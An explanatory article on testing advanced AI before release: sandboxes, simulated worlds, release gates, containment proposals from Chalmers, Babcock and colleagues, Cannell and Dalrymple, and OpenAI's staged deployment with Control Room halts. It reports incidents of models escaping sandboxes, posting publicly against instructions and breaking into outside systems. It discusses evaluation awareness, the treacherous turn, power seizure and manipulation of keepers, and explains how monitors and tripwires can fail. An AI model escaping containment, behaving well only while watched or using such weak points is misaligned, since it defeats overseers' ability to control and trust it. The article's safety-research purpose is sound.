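# Testing powerful AI in sandboxes and simulated worlds before release

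## What sandboxes, simulations and release gates are

Companies that build powerful AI systems test them before release and do much of that testing in artificial environments. The developer runs the system on isolated computers, sets it tasks that resemble real work and watches what it does. If the results are good enough, the system moves to the next stage, for instance from training to use by the company's own staff, and then to public release. Engineers have long used isolation to run programs they don't trust, and simulation to test machines and vehicles.

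Sandboxes and simulations matter more for testing AI systems that act than for testing systems that only answer. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. It can delete a file or send a message before anyone has read its output, so testers need a place where those actions do no harm.

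### Sandboxes and containment

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. (A "regulatory sandbox", by contrast, is a legal arrangement for limited trials under a regulator's supervision.) The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds sandboxes to test advanced models and has published its tools. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation by what it restricts: the tools a model may use, the machine on which its commands run (the *host*), and the network. The model stays outside the sandbox, and a separate control program runs each of its commands inside. "A model in a sandbox" therefore means a model whose actions take effect only there.

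Process isolation is the lightest way to protect the host. An operating system runs each program as a process, which can normally see many of the machine's files and many of the other running processes. An isolated process has its own private view of both. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast world events as a simulated calendar advances, each agent can write only to its own workspace. It cannot see the test's code, the test's data set or other agents' runs.

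Containers and virtual machines are heavier forms of sandbox. They differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program has to break through a boundary that the hardware enforces before it reaches the host. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for the university's software staff, calls this a materially stronger boundary. AISI keeps a virtual-machine option for high-risk tests.

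The developer can cut the network connection or filter it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, runs some of its tests on virtual machines with no network card, according to its *Sandbox Network Isolation*. With a filter, a program called a proxy passes on only requests addressed to approved hosts. One of METR's filters also limits most requests to reading, so an agent can fetch a software package but not upload one. Because such a filter checks only the destination and type of request, it does not stop an agent from putting data into a permitted request, and it does not control what the approved host does next.

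Cutting a sandbox off from the internet is safer, but many tasks are impossible without the web. Developers get round this by putting copies of outside material in the sandbox. *FutureSim* blocks live web search and supplies an archive of news articles, limited to those published up to the simulated date. It still needs one outside connection, to the company whose model is under test. In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described an "offline world" for training and testing its strongest models (*Securing our frontier model training environment*). No sandbox is completely closed, because somebody has to put the task in and take the results out. METR's control program, for example, can reach into every sandbox, including those with no network at all.

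*Containment* means the technical barriers that keep an AI system from reaching anything outside its sandbox. These barriers sometimes fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites two recent cases: internal OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation sandbox, and a misconfigured sandbox let an internal Meta model reach the internet.

### Simulation and reversibility

An empty sandbox is secure but almost useless as a test, because the system inside has nothing to do. A simulation gives it something to work with, such as a company's files, a shop with stock and prices, or colleagues who answer messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why agents need this. Testers can judge a chatbot one answer at a time, but they have to find out whether an agent reaches its goals reliably across long and varied tasks, which depends on how it reacts when something goes wrong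 halfway. The agent therefore needs an environment in which it can fail and recover. That environment also has to start out the same for every system so that testers can compare the results.

A *reversible environment* is a test environment whose earlier state the tester can restore, so nothing the system did inside it lasts. In the simplest case, the tester saves a copy of the virtual machine, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and loads the saved copy. When the test has to use an interface to something real, *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping the interface realistic but holding back irreversible actions. Either a person must approve the action, or the system behind the interface accepts the command without carrying it out, so that, for example, the agent can press "send" but no message is sent.

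Restoring works only for what was inside the saved copy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that shows this limit. OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to report only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions told entrants to post their results publicly, and the model got past the sandbox's restrictions and did so. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from a model made by Anthropic, a competitor. A developer can delete a posting but cannot return the world to its state before people learned from it.

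Restoring an environment does not guarantee the same result either. When OpenAI reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved to check its new safeguards, the model did not always attempt the same thing. OpenAI attributed this to randomness in the model and imperfect reconstruction of the original environment.

### Gates and the questions they can answer

A *gate* is a decision point at which a system moves to the next stage only if it meets stated conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into sandboxed research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. The transitions between these stages are natural places for gates. A gate can also fall within a stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation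 before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The ideal form of this documentation is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes this as a goal and does not claim that its own documents meet it yet.

The conditions at a release gate can concern whether the system can get out of its sandbox, what it will do, and how its use will affect society.

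Testers find out whether a capable model can escape a system by telling it to try. AISI runs such tests, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes them for the sandboxes that companies use in daily work, and OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out of its new training environment. A pass means that the tested models did not find a way out with the time and computing power they had. The result does not carry over to the next model. In the contest incident, earlier OpenAI models gave up on the public posting when they met a barrier, but the newer one kept trying for an hour and found a weakness.

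To find out what a system will do on ordinary tasks, when nobody has told it to attack anything, testers have to give it realistic work and watch what it does. Isolation does not help with this. As the Cambridge guide notes, keeping a coding agent away from the host does not show whether its code is correct or safe to use. An escape test does not help much either, because the model was told to try to escape.

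The effects on society come from many people using a system at once, and they can be bad even if each use is harmless. Suppose an assistant writes excellent job applications. In a test with one applicant, it helps. Once every applicant has it, employers can no longer tell from a letter who writes well, and they may switch to a worse way of choosing. Logs of individual conversations don't show this problem, so to see it in advance, a developer has to model a population or release the system in steps and measure the effects.

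One test cannot serve all these purposes, partly because they conflict. A good escape test needs as few connections as possible and a model instructed to attack, while a good behaviour test needs access to email, the web and the company database, and a model without such instructions. Neither test includes a population. Every connection that makes the behaviour test more realistic also gives the system another thing to reach. Many of AISI's evaluations, for example, need outside services that AISI does not control.

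In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) use "sandbox" for any bounded and monitored test environment, including simulators and supervised field trials. They complain that a reviewer can learn very little about the evidence from this common name. Their weakest-link rule for reviewers is that a claim about real use is only as strong as the weakest kind of evidence it depends on, so excellent containment results cannot make up for a missing behaviour test. For the same reason, developers of physical systems such as cars test in a sequence of stages, none of which makes the others redundant.

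### Fidelity and evaluation awareness

*Fidelity* is how closely a test environment matches the conditions that the system will meet in real use. Suppose an agent that handles purchase orders must email a manager for approval before it spends more than a set sum. In the test, a fake email server always delivers the manager's approval at once, and the agent passes a thousand times. In real use, the manager doesn't answer until the next morning, so the agent has to wait for the first time. It might ask again every minute, write to someone else, or treat silence as consent. The test reproduced the right people, rules and messages, but it didn't show how the agent would handle a delay because every reply was immediate.

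Calling an environment "realistic" as a whole therefore makes little sense. Singh and colleagues assess fidelity channel by channel, requiring separate evidence for timing, network behaviour and the sensed surroundings. They also distinguish repeatability from fidelity, so the fake email server's perfect repeatability is not evidence that it is realistic.

No developer can close every such gap in advance. OpenAI writes that test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". It had run the usual tests on its long-running model, but limited use by staff revealed failures that those tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored access under closer monitoring.

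One kind of gap between tests and real use gets worse as models improve. It comes from *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model with this belief may behave differently from how it would in real use, and the test result then no longer predicts its real behaviour. *Evasive Intelligence* compares the problem to malicious software, which can look for traces of an analyst's sandbox and stay harmless while it finds them. The article argues that an agent can also use every tool a tester gives it to inspect the test. It does not claim that AI agents are malware.

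Agents can find the traces. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put an open-source agent into one of its own sandboxes and told it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's full name, reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research and concluded that it was in an evaluation. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in new ways. This shows what clues an agent could find when told to look, and is weaker evidence about agents without that instruction. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) comes closer to that case. Agents in its early runs, which had no sandbox, worked out from the names and layout of nearby folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and began writing notes about what it was testing.

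The remedy there was a sandbox that hid the folders. But AISI points out that an agent can infer that it is in a test when everything has been stripped from its environment, since real workplaces are full of clutter.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that the environment is faithful and the model suspects nothing. There is still a limit to what testing can establish, and it is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the true probability that the system fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

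(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. After 1,000,000 clean trials, it may be as high as about 3 in a million. In both cases the true rate may be far lower, or zero. If a popular system performs 100 million tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 300,000 failures daily, and 3 in a million would mean 300. A developer who wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a million needs about three million clean trials. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, no practical number of trials is enough, and the developer also needs some other argument for safety.

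The formula also makes most real tests look more conclusive than they are, because it assumes independent trials. A developer who runs 50 scenarios 20 times each has 1,000 nominal trials. If failure depends mainly on the scenario, the effective value of n is closer to 50 and the bound is closer to 6%. Escape attempts fit the assumption worst, because an agent that keeps working at a barrier learns from each failed attempt, so an hour of failures is poor evidence that the next hour's attempts will fail.

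The trials must also resemble real use, and the testers must be able to notice failures. Some developers now draw their trials from past conversations with real users, which helps make them realistic. But if a model recognises the trials as tests, even a million trials without a failure show only that it rarely fails when it recognises a test.

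## Early proposals for sealed containers and simulated worlds

Philosophers and computer scientists were designing containers for dangerous AI well before any AI system needed one. Most had in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable. They had no such system to experiment on, so their designs are mainly arguments about what testing an AI in isolation could prove.

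### Chalmers's leakproof world

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked how people could check that a smarter-than-human AI was benign before giving it free access to the world. A robot body would be a bad place to start, since a robot competes with people for space and energy and can injure them. Chalmers proposed building the AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely while its makers observed its behavior in many environments. A blog post, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), reports an earlier talk in which he presented the idea. In the talk he bet on simulated evolution as the way to reach such intelligence, so the AI would evolve inside the virtual world that contained it.

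Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means the rapid growth in intelligence that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems. The laws of the simulated world would give its inhabitants no way to escape. He called this rule "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that frees people from a simulation.

He then argued that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that has no effect on people is no use to them. They have to at least observe it, and whatever they observe has already leaked out. Observation also gives the AI some influence over its keepers, who will have some way to connect it to the internet or to machinery because many of the benefits they hope for depend on that. An AI that can talk to them can promise to cure diseases, and one that can't talk but has read human writing can work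 out what they would like to see and act accordingly.

Chalmers therefore wanted to restrict what goes in as well. He proposed that the makers not talk to the AI or give it information about people, and that they leave as few signs as possible that somebody designed its world. He thought a superintelligence would still almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but these restrictions might hold earlier, weaker systems for a while. If those systems turned out badly, the makers would leave them in isolation. He suggested slowing the simulation down instead of switching them off, which might be a form of genocide if they are conscious. If the systems turned out well, the makers would remove the barriers one at a time, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems physical bodies and access to their own code. Each removal is a gate in the sense defined above.

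Simulating a whole physical world, including the AI's own brain, takes enormous computing power. A less demanding method is to simulate a simple world and run the AI's mind on a separate program, as video games do with their characters. Inhabitants who looked inside their own heads would then find no brain, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are separate substances. They would also find it hard to improve their own minds, which he counted as a possible advantage because researchers could study them without worrying about runaway growth.

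Developers have kept the idea of opening barriers in stages but have dropped Chalmers's rule about input. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, so it starts out with the information he wanted to keep from it.

### The container as an engineering problem

Chalmers left open how to build a sealed environment. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treated this as a computer security problem. They begin with an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. To such a system, a bug in the game is as much a part of the world as electricity is to people. Human players have already used bugs to skip levels and to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number the game can store. An AGI might do the same and then find that a flaw in the program running the game allows a still higher number.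 By exploiting that flaw, it would gain access to the host machine, having broken out of two environments and earned a reward each time, without needing any hostility towards people.

The example leads to a circular problem. Researchers learn what an AGI can do and what it is after mainly by testing it. If it is capable enough to attack the test environment, the test that would have revealed this is itself dangerous. The container therefore has to be secure against a system more intelligent than its makers expect. Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for it:

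- It blocks every input and output channel that the developers did not intend, including anything that would carry information from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging data, so that researchers see the computation that took place and not a version that the system chose to show them.
- It supports tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong. The system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
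- It makes runs reproducible, so that the same inputs and the same random seed always lead to the same behaviour.
- It returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It stops tests that run at the same time from communicating with each other.

Many of the requirements on this list protect the evidence rather than the outside world, so the three authors do not think it is enough to disconnect a computer from every network, because an isolated machine can still produce falsified logs. The reproducibility requirement has proved hard to meet, as OpenAI found when it reran the long-running model.

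No software in 2016 met all six requirements. The paper reviews four existing kinds of barrier: programming languages that rule out certain operations, physical disconnection, operating system restrictions, and virtual machines. Each had known weaknesses, so the paper proposed layering them. An attacker would have to break the inner layers before reaching the outer ones, and alarms in the outer layers would alert the developers in the meantime. If each of two layers fails once in a hundred attacks, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Independence is doubtful, though, because an attacker skilled enough to break one layer is more likely to break the next. The follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), therefore called for different kinds of mechanisms, so that a single flaw would not defeat them all.

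Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment by how much it hinders the developer. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely impedes it. One heavy measure lets the AGI answer only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone reads them, which gives it almost no opportunity to manipulate the reader. They expected companies in a race to refuse measures of this kind. They also warned that a secure container could still fail if a researcher found it too awkward and disabled an essential part to get on with the job.

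The 2017 guidelines list other weaknesses. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product checked for the paper had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Graphics processors, on which most AI runs, need deep access to the host machine. Developers are tempted to switch off tripwires that give false alarms. People can also be manipulated. In informal experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a contained AI and talked other players into letting him out, although they would have gained money by refusing. Hiding information from the AGI makes manipulation harder, but it conflicts with another safety method, *value learning*, in which a system learns what people want, because that system needs the same facts about people that a manipulator would use.

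### Cannell's simulated worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell returned to Chalmers's idea of a virtual world and worked out how to run the test. Cannell expected AGI to resemble the human brain and to get its knowledge from the environment it grew up in. Developers could therefore raise AI agents in a "simbox" (simulation sandbox), a low-technology or fantasy world whose inhabitants have no concept of computers or simulations. The agents would learn, and would compete or cooperate to survive. Panels of human judges would score how altruistically each agent acted, and could inspect its thoughts as well as its actions. The scores would never enter the simulation, so the agents could not learn to please the judges.

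Cannell gives two reasons for keeping the agents ignorant. An AGI that had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation might be hard to contain. More importantly, that knowledge would spoil the test, because an agent that believes it is being judged has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges can no longer tell whether it is altruistic.

Agents can get this belief from religion as well as from computers, and Cannell regards religion as the harder design problem. Agents who expect a god to reward kindness after death also have a selfish reason to be kind. World designers should therefore write belief systems without divine judgement, or with a judgement that depends on something unrelated to altruism. Cannell notes that human history is not encouraging, since many societies came to believe in some form of judgement after death, though early Confucianism and parts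 of Greek philosophy are exceptions.

In each world, magic takes the place of technology, so an agent clever enough to master it can win overwhelming power within the simulation. The story builds up to the winner's choice between giving up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else and keeping permanent power at their expense. The developers could also copy the losing agents out of several such worlds and ask which world they would want to live in, as a second measure of how well each winner treated the others.

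These worlds test designs for AI more than individual agents. A developer tries out a design in simulation, then trains the final system outside it with access to modern knowledge, which Cannell estimates adds about one extra training run. The agent that passes the test is therefore not the one put into use. The plan also assumes that developers can reach human-level ability without human text. Cannell doubted that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would reach AGI in its 2022 form. The industry kept scaling up models trained on internet text, which cannot be kept ignorant of computers.

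### A gate that asks for proof

In both simulated worlds, testers watch a system and infer what it is like. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) wanted a condition for release that does not depend on this inference. They argue that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

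The design has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right. No output reaches the world unless it passes the verifier's check.

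In the simplest version, society first sets a limit, δ, on the acceptable probability of a violation. For each output, the verifier calculates an upper bound, U, on the probability that the output would violate the specification according to the world model. The output passes only if

U ≤ δ

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that judges whether a laboratory may synthesise a given DNA sequence. The specification excludes sequences that could help to produce dangerous substances, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. If the verifier can show that the risk is below the limit, it issues a certificate and the laboratory may synthesise the sequence. If the bound on the risk is too high, or the verifier cannot find one, it blocks the sequence, so it will sometimes reject harmless sequences because nobody can prove them harmless. The check does not depend on why the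 AI approved the sequence or on whether anyone understands the AI's inner workings.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part of their proposal. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a standard set of tests at level 2 and automated red-teaming at level 4. Ordinary sandbox tests are all in the lower half. Only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want, because at those levels the verifier must show how much it has left unchecked or prove a bound. The scale for world models starts with having none and rises through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect and causal models that human experts have fully audited to models checked against the laws of physics.

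A proof about the model is only as good as the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe within the model for n steps. The system is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of having no errors is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must be approved again or shut down. During that period, a monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they diverge, a simpler backup system takes over and brings things to a safe state.

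Critics might say that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the AI systems people fear most are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough to model. This shows at most that a good model could exist. A neural network may predict people very well without containing a model that any expert could audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least requires them to be written down where a regulator can dispute them.

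Writing the specification may be even harder. Engineers can define "no collision" for a robot, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice from a chatbot. A rough definition may work until a capable system optimises for it and finds harmful advice that the definition doesn't rule out.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, committed £59 million to this approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by Dalrymple, began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

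Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he had stopped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

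ARIA also later dropped the second phase of its planned demonstrations in physical industries. The agency had hoped to offer a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this hope rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which events had disproved. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

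ARIA's programme never tested the general gatekeeper, so its change of course is not evidence that the method fails. ARIA stopped expecting developers to route their models through such a gate. The programme now applies the mathematics to a smaller target, software such as a firewall, which AI agents write and a proof checker accepts or rejects. A specification for such software is far easier to write than one for everything an AI might do in the world. Ammann points out that the approach has worked before. In a US military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter.

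### If the system behaves well only while contained

The best-known objection to testing an AI in a box comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Muehlhauser (2021) quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild*. Good behaviour in the box doesn't show that an AI is friendly, because an unfriendly AI that is intelligent enough will also behave well, knowing it will achieve more of its aims once its keepers let it out. Bostrom calls the later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

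In terms of probability, the objection is about how much a pass should change a tester's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is safe after a pass are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

If safe and unsafe systems are equally sure to pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of safety. But this is only true if the unsafe system never gives itself away. If it does so in 1% of trials, independently each time, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so 300 clean trials raise the odds of safety about twentyfold. The objection is therefore strongest against a system that knows it is being tested, cares about what happens afterwards and never slips. A failed test is informative in any case, so sandboxes remain useful for rejecting systems even if a pass is weak grounds for approval.

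The designs answer Bostrom in different ways. Cannell removes the motive for pretending, since an agent unaware of an outside world cannot behave well in order to reach it. This reply is sound, but companies cannot use it if their models were trained on text about AI testing, and developers now measure how often their models treat a situation as a possible test. Babcock and colleagues would look beyond behaviour, using tripwires to detect a plan to deceive, but they admitted in 2017 that nobody could yet design these because nobody knew how an AGI would represent its plans. Dalrymple and colleagues make motive irrelevant, because even an unfriendly system's output has to pass the verifier. This is the best of the three replies, but only where somebody can write the specification.

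### If the system gets out

Several writers thought containment was hopeless from the start. The 2017 guidelines cite the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that nobody can control intelligence. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want a container for use while developers are still finding mistakes in a design, because experience with software suggests that the first attempt will contain some. They argue that a system no longer needs a container once it has learned human values and accepts correction.

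Cannell is more confident and puts the risk of escape from a simbox close to zero. He argues that a mind can do only what its education allows. A genius born in a village in 400 BCE might become a Plato, or more likely a farmer, but would not break into a computer. How far this argument holds depends on how much a mind can work out from very little evidence, which experts disagree about. The guidelines report Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligence could infer much about the world from a tiny amount of data. They also cite the opposing view of Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, that knowledge takes long and gradual observation.

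A proof-based gate does not remove the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect of the system that matters for safety. The computer running the system can cause such effects, and attackers have broken formally verified software through physical flaws in the hardware beneath it. The paper's long-term answer is to verify the hardware too, from the sensors and memory upwards.

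Today's developers cannot use Cannell's defence, so they are left with the more modest position of Babcock and colleagues. OpenAI's contest incident also showed that an AI does not have to be superintelligent to escape.

### If a weak system says little about a strong one

The obvious precaution is to test weak systems first, because their escape would do little damage. The testers must then predict how a stronger system will behave. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes how an agent that cooperates while weak can turn against people once it is stronger, even if it never deceived them. A weak agent may prefer honest trade because trade is the best it can get. Past some level of ability, it can take what it wants by force or resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

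An agent can switch suddenly from trading with its neighbour to trying to seize everything, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose it gains 6 from trading, while trying to seize everything gains it 10 if it succeeds and loses it 10 if it fails. If the probability of success is q, seizing is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, on average. This exceeds 6 only when q is above 0.8. Testers who study the agent at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 will see it cooperate every time, with no downward trend to warn them.

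The testers may not notice when the agent reaches the threshold. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* describes an agent, L, that becomes able to harm another agent, S. In a very simple world, S can watch for an obvious sign, such as L pointing an arrow, but S has no such sign to rely on when L has more options than anyone can list.

In reply, Chalmers proposed going slowly, with the first AI systems strongly preferring not to create successors so that people can study each generation before deciding on the next. Smaller steps make a dangerous change less likely to surprise people, but some generation will still be the first to cross the threshold of danger, and results from earlier generations don't show which one.

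Cannell's final choice addresses the objection more directly, because the agent has already won when it decides and faces the temptation of overwhelming power inside the simulation. The result carries over to the real world only if magical power in a fantasy kingdom tempts the agent as real power would. The result must also hold after the last training run, in which the developer teaches a new system of the same design everything that the simulation left out.

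In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the same verifier checks each new version of a system, so nobody needs to predict a version's behavior from its predecessor's. The specification, which takes a lot of work to write, can also be reused. But the world model has to cover everything the stronger system can do. If it leaves out a way the system can influence people, the verifier may approve a harmful output with a valid proof.

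## OpenAI's stages between training and public release

Chalmers wanted the makers of an AI to remove its barriers one at a time, and OpenAI now does roughly that. It trains and tests a new model in sandboxes, then lets its own staff use the model outside them, and then offers it to the public. OpenAI published this sequence on 18 November 2026, and the Japanese online newspaper 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and the safeguards around it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release.

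OpenAI uses four kinds of protection. It trains the model to act as its developers intend (*alignment*), limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach (*isolation*), automatically blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that somebody can intervene. Nobody can count on a model's alignment during training, so OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring at first. A public model has to work in other people's systems, where OpenAI cannot isolate it, so alignment and automatic blocking matter more by release.

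Everyone who runs the reviews works for OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines some of the decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, oversees the process. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

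### Research, and the 35-second halt

In the research stage, OpenAI lets a model access only what is in its sandbox, and it trains its frontier models without an internet connection. It tightened these rules after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is strict this early for several reasons. The models have not yet had all their safety training. Researchers also run them in larger groups than the public does. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. And a training run produces far more actions than people can review individually.

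Automatic monitors check everything a frontier model does. If they detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert the security team and the job stops automatically. OpenAI also tests how easy each model is to monitor. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down.

A system called Control Room carries out the halts. It covers every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026). The output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt happens on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. The delay occurs because those servers briefly reuse the result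 of each check on whether a job still has permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model gained limited internet access. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A fast switch would have made little difference if most of that time was spent deciding whether to stop it. Automatic stops avoid this delay, but only for behaviour that somebody anticipated.

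### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI wants teams to document how they train, contain and monitor a model before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement would add a gate inside the research stage. OpenAI set out its guidelines on 28 September 2026, eight days after that incident. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, goes through them point by point.

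The team should check its training data both automatically and by hand. It should also look for faulty exercises that let a model score highly without doing the task (*reward hacking*), and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. To contain the model, the team should protect the sandbox and its underlying infrastructure with several layers of security, keep attacking both to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of everything the agents do. The monitors should be sensitive enough to catch every known kind of misbehaviour. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline.

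Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or vice-president of research. Each of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

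OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if a discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. It also wants to be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers, so one model's faults can spread to others that have passed their own tests. OpenAI says that after a serious incident, a company should run experiments to find the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

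The dissent report is probably the most useful of these ideas. People who want to start a training run tend to find reasons to think it is safe, and a colleague whose job is to disagree makes that harder. But everyone with a veto is an executive of a company that wants the run to succeed.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case concerns a particular system in a given context. An aircraft's design is largely settled by the time anyone argues that it is safe, but training keeps changing the model, so a month into a run the model may be rather different from the one for which the safety argument was sound.

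### Internal deployment

After the next gate, the model leaves the sandbox and staff start using it for real work, for example in an employee version of ChatGPT. It can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, because the model's mistakes can damage the systems the company uses to build and run everything else.

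Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for a particular failure, such as getting round a security restriction, and others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI also turns on the filters that the public version will have to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff who use Codex must normally run it with Auto-Review, which flags actions that look risky and refers them back to the user. The monitors still check everything the model does, especially for confidential data leaving the company.

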